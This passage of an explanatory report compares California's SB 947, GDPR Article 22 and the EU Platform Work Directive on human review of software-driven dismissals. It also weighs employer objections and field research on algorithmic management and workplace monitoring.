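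The rule on proof is more favourable to workers. Once an official has shown that software played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But the clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the rest of the act no longer mentions deactivation, and it leaves out termination. An employer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to prove anything about a dismissal, though a court would probably treat firing someone for low output as discipline.

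### What legislators removed

The stray word is left over from the version of the bill that the Assembly's labour committee considered on 10 June 2026, which was much stronger than the one Newsom signed.

| | June 2026 draft | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination |
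| Human's task under primary reliance | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the same data |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of data, plus the software's output and supporting evidence | A description of the data |
| Customer ratings | Banned as the only or main input to employment decisions | No rule |
| Using individual data to set pay | Banned unless the employer can justify it | No rule |
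| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only as a means of punishing workers for using their legal rights |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | No such right in the act |

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which summarises successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators removed workers' right to sue first. The last round of amendments replaced "worker" with "employee", removed deactivation from the bill, substituted a description of the data for a copy and postponed the start to July 2027. The labour commissioner was also allowed, but no longer required, to enforce the act. The Assembly then passed the bill by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate accepted the changes by 28 to 10.

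The June draft would have helped a driver who loses his account over a locked gate, because it covered contractors and stopped the company from relying mainly on customers' ratings. The important loss for the packer is the independent investigation, which would have required her manager to find out something that the scanner didn't already show.

SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers to notify job applicants as well as workers when they used AI in workplace decisions, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. Its successor, SB 947, does not require notice to applicants, and it entitles employees to notice only after the software has counted against them. SB 7 would also have taken effect in January 2026, eighteen months before SB 947.

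SB 7 and SB 947 differ less on human review than their publicity implies. In *CA Legislature OK's McNerney's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 7 as a ban on relying "primarily" on software without human oversight. A year later, the office described SB 947 as a ban on relying "solely" on it. But SB 947 also requires a human check when the employer relies primarily on software, and its weakness is that this check can consist of very little.

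### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers employees, contractors and bank customers alike. Losing a job or an account with a platform is easily significant enough to qualify.

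An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent rarely helps an employer, because a worker who fears for her job can't freely refuse. The contract exception is more open to argument. An employer could claim that it can't manage thousands of contracts by hand, but a worker could reply that companies have always been able to fire people without software.

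An employer that uses the contract or consent exception must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. That intervention may come after the decision has taken effect, whereas SB 947 requires human involvement beforehand.

Whether the article applies therefore depends on the meaning of "solely". European data protection authorities said in guidelines they finalised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this interpretation, an employer cannot avoid the article just by having someone press a button, even though a literal reading would allow it.

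The EU's Court of Justice extended the article further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked the agency to explain the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied the score and the lender decided whether to lend.

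The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so.

Workers can face the same problem when an employer buys a scoring system from a vendor. If the vendor scores a packer's risk of poor performance and her manager nearly always follows the score, the ruling suggests that the score is already a decision under Article 22, even though the manager signs the letter. It is less clear how far the ruling extends to an employer that scores its own staff, because only one company is involved and the gap that worried the court doesn't arise in the same way. But it would be odd if an employer could avoid Article 22 by bringing the same software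 in-house.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception. Its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would remove a worker's best argument against an employer that claims it had to automate dismissals. The safeguards would remain, so she could still demand that a person look at her case afterwards.

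### Stronger rules for platforms

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, largely avoids the argument over "solely". Most of its rules apply to systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't escape them by adding a manager. These rules protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees.

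Articles 7 to 9 limit the data platforms can collect and require them to explain how they use it. A platform may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work, or predict whether someone will join a union. It must assess the risks to workers' data and ask workers for their views. By a worker's first working day, the platform must also provide information about the automated systems that directly affect him, including the main factors used in those systems, the relative importance of each, and the grounds on which the platform can close his account.

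Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how decisions that software takes or supports affect the people working for them. The staff who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. If they find that decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must prevent further violations, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. SB 947 has no equivalent, so a Californian employer could correct one packer's file without changing the rule that produced the error.

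Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to close or restrict an account. According to the directive's preamble, restricting an account includes limiting someone's access to assignments. But the directive doesn't define what it means for a human to take a decision. The competence and protection requirements apply to the people in charge of oversight, and Article 10 doesn't expressly extend them to whoever closes the account.

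Article 11 gives a worker the right to an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and to discuss it with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority for that role. If the platform closes his account or refuses to pay him, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantive written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

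The directive's deadlines for reviewing and correcting a decision can conflict. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, by 15 March. It could therefore reply on time and already be nine days late in restoring the account. National legislators could fix this by counting both periods from the request, but that would set a later correction deadline than the directive allows.

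Article 11 also has an exception that could matter to many self-employed workers. It does not apply to "business users" under a separate 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on fairness and transparency. Some people who sell their services directly to consumers through an app may qualify as business users. They would keep the right to have a human decide whether to close their account but lose the directive's procedure for challenging the decision.

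Articles 12 and 13 protect only those who are employees in law or in fact. Platforms must assess whether their systems cause accidents, strain or stress, and may not use them in a way that "puts undue pressure" on workers. They must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing a system. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the directive presumes that he is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, which makes it easier to qualify for these rights.

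Data protection authorities can impose fines for violations of Articles 7 to 11, up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. On that day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", which suggests that some had not finished. Under EU law, a directive by itself does not impose duties on private companies, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't sue his platform under Article 10 or 11 until that country passes its own law.

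### Extending the rule to ordinary employers

A packer in a European warehouse gets none of the directive's protections, because she doesn't work through a platform. She is covered by the GDPR and her country's dismissal law. The EU's AI Act classes software that evaluates or dismisses workers as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. Aloisi and De Stefano conclude that even together, these laws don't cover every tool that conventional employers use.

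The European Parliament has asked for a law that would require a human decision-maker. Its employment committee backed the idea in November 2025, recommending that employers not rely solely on algorithms to hire or fire, according to MLex's *New bill should prevent hiring, firing based on algorithms, say EU lawmakers* (2025). The full Parliament sent its request to the Commission the following month. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, and it may refuse the request if it gives reasons.

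The Commission has instead included algorithmic management in its planned Quality Jobs Act, which also covers health and safety. It consulted on the package until 28 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would ban algorithms from firing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. The ban would extend the platform rule on dismissal to warehouses, shops and offices.

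The drafts also cover monitoring. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a ban on using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities from brain data, with possible exceptions for uses such as detecting fatigue in dangerous jobs. Governments would also have to keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate. The Commission scheduled the act for 15 December 2026 and could change the text before adopting it.

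Euronews' *IA au travail* (2026) describes the leaked text as a draft directive. Even if the Commission adopts it, the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on it, and each country would then have to write it into law. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, a European packer would not get a human decision-maker until the end of 2031.

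Legislators elsewhere are considering similar rules. In the United States, a federal bill that Representative Suzanne Bonamici introduced in December 2025 would ban relying solely on software for hiring, pay, scheduling and firing, and would give workers a right to appeal, according to Congress.wiki's *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025). The International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, has drawn up a convention on platform work, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

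### A thirty-second approval

Suppose software recommends a dismissal and a manager approves it thirty seconds later. She has the authority to refuse. Her screen shows the worker's score, the minimum score and the recommendation, and she opens nothing else. The worker could be the packer, a warehouse employee, or a self-employed courier whose average rating fell after one late parcel.

| | SB 947 | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
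|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the packer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protects the courier? | No | Yes | Yes, though Article 11 excludes business users |
| Is the approval enough? | Probably not, but a small change to the screen could make it so | Probably not | Perhaps, on a literal reading |
| What the worker can demand | A notice, and a description of her data | If software in effect decided alone: human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | Written reasons, a contact person and a review |
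| Highest standard penalty | $500 per violation | €20 million or 4% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

In California, the packer's employer would say that it had not relied solely on software, because a person with the power to refuse had approved the dismissal. The act doesn't define "solely", so a prosecutor could reply that the manager's click added no judgement. Even if that argument failed, the prosecutor might still win, because the employer clearly relied primarily on the output and so someone had to corroborate it. It is hard to call the manager's check corroboration, since she only compared two numbers on her screen and never looked at the scans behind them.

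The employer could easily solve this problem by having the screen also list the boxes, hours and gaps for each failed shift. The manager could then check the arithmetic in the same thirty seconds and arguably comply. The June draft would have made compliance much harder by requiring an independent investigation, which nobody can conduct in thirty seconds.

The test under European data protection law is whether the manager had any real influence on the decision. She had the authority to change it, but she didn't consider all the relevant data, so under the data protection authorities' guidelines her approval looks like a token gesture. A Dutch appeal court took that view of some of Uber's driver deactivations in 2023. The dismissal would then count as solely automated and be unlawful unless an exception applied. If a vendor supplied the score, the worker could also rely on the SCHUFA ruling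 to reach the same result.

But if the manager had spent twenty minutes on the file and spoken to the packer, Article 22 would no longer apply, because it covers only fully automated decisions. The packer would lose her right under that article to contest the decision, even if it was a bad one. She could still request a copy of her personal data under the GDPR and challenge the dismissal under national employment law.

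Under the directive, by contrast, the requirement of a human decision is the least certain part of the courier's case. The platform could argue that a human did make the decision, and a court would have to decide whether the EU meant to require more than that. The preamble gives the courier some support, because it justifies the rule by the serious impact of these decisions, and a person who clicks to approve them by reflex does nothing about that impact.

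Whether or not he wins that argument, the platform owes him written reasons and access to a competent contact person, because software supported the decision, however long the manager spent on it. Unless he counts as a business user, he can also tell the platform about the locked gate, and it must reply within two weeks. The platform can still refuse to restore his account if it hasn't violated his rights.

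In all three cases, the dispute may depend on proving what the manager did, but the packer knows only that a letter arrived. SB 947 requires the employer to prove that it complied, and the directive lets courts order the platform to hand over evidence. That evidence will often exist, because a system that records every pause between a packer's scans can also record when her manager opened and approved the file.

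## The case for leaving the choice of tools to employers

Once SB 947 takes effect, a manager in California who fires a packer mainly because of a software score will have to corroborate the score, send her a written notice and name someone she can contact, none of which will be required if the manager fires her on a hunch. The best argument against the act is that employers should answer for unlawful dismissals however managers reach them, and that the choice of tool shouldn't matter when a dismissal is lawful. Adding requirements only when managers use software also gives employers a reason to go back to relying on hunches.

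Employers add that software applies one standard to everyone, leaves less room for favouritism, matches people with work more quickly, can detect hazards and keeps a record that a court can examine. Field studies support some of these claims much better than others.

### Newsom's veto and the business objections

Newsom vetoed SB 7, the earlier bill, on 13 October 2025. In his letter, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he accepted that employers' unregulated use of such software can harm workers in some cases. But he objected that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements" on any business using "even the most innocuous tools". He also disliked its ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, because he thought ratings could help employers reward good workers. Forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered automated dismissals, and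 he wanted to see how well they worked before enacting more.

Business groups had made similar complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies wrote in *Request for Veto* (2025) that SB 7 regulated "even low-risk applications" at employers of every size. SHRM (2025), an association of human resources professionals, asked for "a more measured approach". State Senator Steven Choi objected in *Veto Request* (2025) that the bill applied even where a human took part in the decision.

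When McNerney returned with SB 947, the opponents included grocers, manufacturers, Uber, and the associations representing California's cities and counties. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of the March draft, quotes several of their letters. The Chamber's coalition warned that a ban on predicting behaviour would outlaw software that banks use to look for fraud, including fraud by their own staff. Local governments cited hospital software that reveals drug theft or incorrect prescribing. A hospital that disciplined a nurse over the software's findings would have to meet the bill's notice and review requirements.

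The manufacturers' association objected mainly to the delay. It conceded that investigating one case at a small firm is not difficult, but said that a factory with thousands of workers relies on software for routine attendance and productivity flags. It argued that human resources staff would have to repeat the software's work, and that discipline would be "dramatically slowed".

Opponents also complained about cost and duplication. The business coalition told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation for even the smallest employer. Judging by similar bills, the state's labour department would also need at least millions of dollars a year to administer SB 947. The coalition pointed out that California already bans discriminatory pay, and counties worried about complying with several overlapping sets of rules.

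These objections to the drafts were reasonable, but they apply less to the act that Newsom signed, because legislators had removed or narrowed the provisions on ratings, prediction and lawsuits. Corroborating a score may also take only minutes. Some opponents still wanted more changes, and the Business Software Alliance, which lobbies for the software industry, opposed the bill as late as 25 August in its letter *SB 947 (McNerney) Employment* (2026).

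Newsom had also complained that SB 7 "fails to directly address incidents of misuse", and one of McNerney's own examples supports his complaint. The software developer who lost three weeks' pay was Ibrahim Diallo. His company had laid off his manager, who then failed to renew Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system marked Diallo as a former employee and sent orders to disable his accounts and escort him from the building.

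Diallo needed someone with the power to cancel the orders. The bill might not have helped him, because no program had scored him or predicted anything about him, and the bill's definition excluded "identity and access management tools".

### The privacy rules that Newsom wanted to try first

The law firm Crowell & Moring describes SB 947 as an answer to the concerns in Newsom's veto letter. The bill answered his objections to advance notices and the ban on ratings. But he had also wanted to wait for evidence on the privacy rules, and there was still none when he signed.

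The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Their effective date was 1 January 2026, but businesses had until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). No employer had yet had to meet those requirements when Newsom signed SB 947 in September 2026.

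The CCPA requirements for automated decisionmaking technology apply to software that makes a significant decision, such as a dismissal, without human involvement. An employer that uses such software must tell workers beforehand how it works and, if they ask, explain the logic and the outcome in their case. Wilson (2025) explains in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* that the employer must also let workers opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

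The test for human involvement is stricter than SB 947's test for corroboration. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager who approves a dismissal in thirty seconds after looking only at the score would fail this test, and her employer would owe the packer an explanation and either an opt-out or an appeal. But, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer whose manager reads the rest of the file avoids these requirements.

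The rules are narrow partly because businesses asked for narrow rules. An early draft also covered software that substantially helped a person decide. CalChamber (2025) argued that the agency was exceeding its authority and that the rules should cover only decisions made without human involvement. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition, citing public comments, and dropped a requirement to notify people of decisions that went against them. It also changed the rules on allocating work so that they apply only to employees. A self-employed courier is therefore covered if software closes his account, but not if it stops offering him deliveries.

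The rules also generally bind only medium-sized and large for-profit employers, according to Littler, a law firm that represents employers. SB 947 covers county hospitals, for example, but these rules do not. Newsom accurately described the problem as "partially covered."

### Assignment raises output more reliably than surveillance

The economic case for algorithmic management is strongest where software has information that a human dispatcher lacks. Thomas Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) used a national survey of American trucks to compare those with and without computers that sent the truck's location to dispatchers. In 1997, the advanced versions raised the use of a truck's capacity by 13 per cent, because dispatchers could find the nearest truck and arrange a load for its return trip. Hubbard did not assign the computers at random, so he had to adjust for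 differences between the trucks.

Ride-hailing software has a similar advantage. Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, compared UberX drivers with taxi drivers in several American cities. The share of working time spent with a passenger in the car was, on average, about 30 per cent higher for UberX drivers. The software explains only part of the difference, because Uber also had more drivers than any one taxi company and taxi regulations kept some cabs from picking up passengers.

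*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised experiment at an Alibaba warehouse in China that found a larger effect for a different reason. Half of the pickers received their product lists from a machine and half from a person, and both used the same rule to assign them. Over 15 days, the pickers who thought an algorithm was assigning their work were 16 to 18 per cent more efficient and rated the process as much fairer. The others probably suspected the person of giving the easy lists to friends. Since the machine's assignments were no better than the person's, an employer might get some of the same gain by publishing the rule.

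Software that advises workers can also help them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Performance became more uniform because novices gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The agents could ignore the suggestions, so the study is weak evidence for software that gives orders.

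The results for monitoring and evaluation are mixed. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that flagged likely theft by waiters. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from existing waiters changing their behaviour, and their tips rose too. The owners chose to install the software, but at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those that did not yet have it.

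*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at a financial technology company. Employees performed better with AI-generated feedback than with feedback from managers, but telling them that the feedback came from AI reduced their performance. An employer that depends on the gain therefore has a reason to keep its use of AI secret from employees.

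The restaurants may also be unusual. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, although it did increase stress. An average across such different jobs can hide successes like the restaurants, but the finding counts against any general claim that more monitoring means more output.

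Gains from monitoring can also fade. Staats, Dai, Hofmann and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units where electronic badges recorded whether staff washed their hands. Compliance rose sharply at first, then gradually declined over three and a half years. In units that switched the system off, compliance fell below its original level, perhaps because being monitored had become staff's reason for washing their hands.

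Measurement seems to work best when it covers most of the job. In *A Numbers Game*, Ranganathan and Benson (2020) found that a live count of each worker's output at an Indian garment factory raised productivity on simple tasks and lowered it on complex ones. Workers may also have good reasons to avoid being watched. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes hanging curtains around randomly chosen production lines at a huge mobile phone factory in China. Those lines became 10 to 15 per cent more productive. Workers had been hiding their own improvements to the process from managers, who would have seen the changes as breaking the rules.

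Some workers game the measures used to manage them. In 2020, Bloomberg reported that delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees outside an Amazon delivery station because the software offered jobs to the closest phone. Wells Fargo's software gave employees a reason to produce keystrokes that nobody needed, and in 2024 the bank fired more than a dozen of them after allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy.

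None of these studies tests whether a company does better when software makes the final decision to dismiss someone. A trucking firm could keep the 13 per cent gain Hubbard found and still have a manager decide every dismissal. In the restaurants, the software only sent reports to managers, who decided what to do about them. This weakens the argument an employer might make that monitoring works only if workers expect swift punishment.

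### Hazards

Lobbyists for local government also said that SB 947 might discourage the use of such tools for workplace safety. There is good evidence that monitoring can reduce dangerous driving, but in one study much of the reduction came from coaching by supervisors. *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System* (Bell, Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested a device that detected harsh manoeuvres, such as sudden braking, in 315 vehicles belonging to two American companies. Some drivers saw only a warning light in the cab, while others also watched videos of their driving with a supervisor who coached them.

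Drivers who received only the lights did no better than drivers who received no feedback, while those who also received coaching improved significantly more than either other group. This result supports an employer's freedom to install the device. It also suggests that the employer should spend money on supervisors, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that human involvement just repeats the software's work.

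### What managers do with discretion

Employers have a stronger argument when they say that human managers are biased and inconsistent. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009), in *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, studied a British fruit farm where managers earned a fixed wage. The managers favoured workers they had social ties with, regardless of ability, which reduced the farm's output. When the researchers introduced bonuses based on team productivity, the managers helped the most able workers instead. Software is one way to address favouritism, but the farm did so by changing how managers were paid.

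Managers also disagree about the same worker, whereas a count of the boxes a packer fills doesn't depend on who is counting. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of nearly 4,500 managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and found that more than half of the variation came from the habits of the individual raters.

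These judgements can hurt some groups more than others. Benson, Li and Shue (2022) examined the records of almost 30,000 management-track employees at a large American retailer in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*. Women received higher performance scores than men but lower potential scores, and the lower potential scores explained up to half of the gap in promotions. Managers had underrated the women, who went on to outperform men with the same potential score.

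A program's consistency is an advantage only if it applies a fair standard. A program that promoted people on measured performance alone would have treated these women better, but one that learned from managers' past scores for potential would have repeated their mistake at every shop.

Customer ratings, which Newsom defended, have the same problem. Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles (2025), in *Scale Dichotomization Reduces Customer Racial Discrimination and Income Inequality*, studied an online platform for home repairs that based pay partly on ratings. Under a five-star system, customers gave workers who weren't white slightly lower ratings, and these workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same work. The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down, and the gap disappeared. This supports Newsom's view that a ban on ratings would be too blunt, but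 it also shows that ratings can be unfair in ways a manager reviewing one worker's file would not notice.

Employers use management software more on some groups than on others, so it doesn't hold everyone to one standard. McNerney cited a 2024 national survey in which 63 per cent of Black workers and 52 per cent of Latino workers reported some form of automated management, compared with 35 per cent of white workers. Everyone in a warehouse may be subject to the same automated rule while the company's executives still answer to a human boss who can excuse a bad day.

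Software's written record is a more dependable advantage. An investigator can rerun a program with one fact about the worker changed and see whether the result changes, but can't do the same with a manager's thinking. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that this could make discrimination much easier to prove, provided the law makes companies keep the data and let investigators examine the program. Their argument therefore supports regulating software as well as using it.

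### Which decisions workers accept from software

Workers don't always prefer a human boss. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee describes an online experiment in which people judged several workplace decisions. They found software about as fair as a manager at assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating performance, which they believed required human judgement.

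In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon ran four laboratory experiments and a larger one with more than 1,600 people in a real organisation. Participants considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them, because they thought it reduced people to numbers and ignored their circumstances. Telling employees that software has removed human bias may therefore not reassure them.

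The Alibaba pickers preferred the machine, but it only handed out lists. A newer experiment suggests that people may accept software in more personal roles. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Of those who could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, although human recruiters made every hiring decision. These applicants did not yet have a job to lose, so the study is weak evidence of how they would feel if the same AI agent later fired them.

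This evidence fits a division of labour in which software assigns work and people judge workers. It supports letting employers choose their own tools for rotas and routes, which SB 947 leaves them free to do anyway, but it is weaker support for giving them that choice in dismissals.

### Whether existing law is enough

Employers say that laws on dismissal, discrimination, safety and privacy already bind them, whatever tools they use. This argument is serious in Britain, at least for employees who qualify for protection from unfair dismissal, because an employer who dismissed them over a bad score would have to justify relying on it.

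In the United States, most employment is "at will", so either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause once a worker has finished a probationary period. Elsewhere, union members and some public employees have similar protection, but most private-sector workers don't. An employer can fire the packer because the scanner was wrong or the conveyor jammed without breaking any law on dismissal.

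Discrimination law does limit at-will employment, and it applies to software. California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated systems since 1 October 2025, as Fisher Phillips notes, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Federal law can also apply to vendors. In 2024 a judge allowed Derek Mobley, a job applicant whom many employers had rejected, to sue the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as those employers' agent.

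But discrimination law protects workers only if they suffered because they belong to a protected group. If the packer went to the toilet more often because she was pregnant, the employer might have had to excuse those minutes, but the law doesn't cover minutes she lost because a supervisor kept her talking or the conveyor broke down. Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to stop prioritising cases about neutral-looking rules that harm one group more than another, the kind of discrimination a software-set quota is most likely to cause. Workers can still bring these cases themselves if they can afford to.

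Safety law has a similar gap. California legislators passed a law on warehouse quotas in 2021 because they thought the general rules on safety and breaks did not deal with quotas well enough. The state's labour commissioner later fined Amazon under that law over written quotas.

Contractors have even less protection, because most American employment law doesn't cover them. California is a partial exception for app-based drivers. Proposition 22 kept them from becoming employees, but it also banned discrimination against them, let a company end a driver's contract only on grounds stated in it, and required an appeals process. On paper, some drivers are better protected against arbitrary dismissal than the at-will packer. But the company writes the contract and can make a low average rating one of the grounds. A driver whose rating fell because of a locked gate could appeal, but the company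 might not have broken any rule.

Employers argue that the law should judge the decision and ignore the tool. This principle is attractive, but it needs a law that judges the decision. New York City adopted one for fast-food chains in 2021, and restaurant associations sued to block it and lost. Once a worker has completed a short probation, the chains may not dismiss them without just cause or a genuine economic reason, whether the complaint came from software or a shift manager. A rule like this would make employers justify relying on either a software score or a manager's hunch, removing the odd contrast between the two.

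## The case for regulating pace and bargaining power instead

A just-cause law would help the packer only when her employer wanted to fire her. Even at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, most workers kept their jobs by working fast enough, and a rule about who approves dismissals wouldn't have slowed the work for any of them. The third camp therefore thinks most of the harm comes from targets, surveillance and employers' power over workers.

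Even a conscientious reviewer leaves pace and bargaining power unchanged. Suppose a manager learns that a jammed conveyor slowed a packer down, and withdraws the packer's dismissal notice. The next morning the packer returns to the same station and the same quota of 100 boxes an hour. By excusing the hardest cases, the manager may make the quota easier for the company to defend.

Labour law professors Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano make a similar point about privacy. An employer could collect the packer's scans lawfully, store them securely and show them to her on request, and still demand a box every 36 seconds. They write that a system can comply with data protection law "while imposing unreasonable work targets, unfair scheduling, or excessive pressure". They add that AI can push targets up, because managers expect more from workers who have it, even when those workers spend much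 of their time correcting its mistakes.

Few people in this camp would drop human review. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee it, along with risk assessments, a duty to suspend harmful systems and collective bargaining over the design of new ones. They worry that legislators will require only human review, and SB 947 gives them some reason to, since legislators dropped its limits on ratings and pay but kept a weakened form of human review.

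### Workers as consumers

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, has made the most detailed case against relying on data rights. *Data Laws at Work* (Dubal 2025) argues that the EU's data laws treat workers as if they were consumers. Workers need their wages, so they can't leave as easily as a shopper who dislikes a website's privacy policy, and employment law lets their boss direct them while they are at work. Telling them about the software and asking for their consent therefore does little for them, and they may be afraid to use even the rights they have. Dubal thinks workers care more about a secure job, reliable pay and dignity than about privacy and transparency.

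Dubal also argues that knowing the rules is less useful when software ranks workers against one another. Under Taylor's system, a machinist could read the instruction card and do what it required. Under Amazon's rule for the slowest 5 per cent, however, a packer who learns how the ranking works and speeds up enough to escape the bottom group pushes a colleague into it. Disclosure may therefore make everyone work harder without reducing the number at risk.

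Pay can work the same way. Some software offers different workers different amounts for the same job, or one worker different amounts on different days, based on predictions of how they will respond. Dubal calls this algorithmic wage discrimination. It is usually lawful if everyone earns at least the minimum wage and the differences don't follow race, sex or another protected trait.

This argument fits some systems much better than others. The packer's quota is a fixed number, and so was the 30-minute limit at Staten Island, so knowing them would help a worker meet the quota or stay within the limit. Ranking is also older than the software, since large American companies were dismissing their lowest-ranked staff in the 1980s based on managers' opinions.

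### What the drivers won in Amsterdam

Dubal's main evidence comes from drivers who used their data rights and won. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, and a British drivers' union brought GDPR claims against Uber and its rival Ola on behalf of eleven drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It rejected the companies' argument that the information was a trade secret and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind its automated decisions, including a "fraud probability score" it kept on each driver.

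The drivers gained little from the ruling. Ola listed factors it used to allocate trips, such as cancellations, distance from the customer and the car's fuel type, but gave no weights, so a driver couldn't tell what would bring him more work. The rules had also changed in the three years since the drivers first asked. Uber still had not supplied adequate information when Dubal wrote, and had instead paid the drivers penalties.

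These cases might only show that the penalties were too small. Large enough penalties would eventually get an answer out of Uber. But a company can still change its rules faster than drivers can go to court to learn them.

A more serious charge against data laws is that they legitimise the systems they regulate. Dubal's own complaint is that the laws are insufficient, but she describes how they could have this effect. The EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers when high-risk AI is managing them, and a worker who then stays in her job appears to have accepted it. Ellie Spangler, a student fellow writing in 2026 for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, finds the same problem in California's new privacy rules. The required notice will probably come with a worker's first-day paperwork, when she is least able to object, and it "produces a record of formal consent".

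Spangler also shows that if software makes more than four decisions about a worker in a year, the employer can afterwards give her a summary of how the system treats similar workers on average instead of explaining her own case. Workers can therefore get less specific explanations when software manages them more closely.

Weak laws can also give politicians a reason to put off stronger ones. Newsom cited the privacy rules when he vetoed SB 7, but he signed SB 947 less than a year later, so the rules caused at most a delay.

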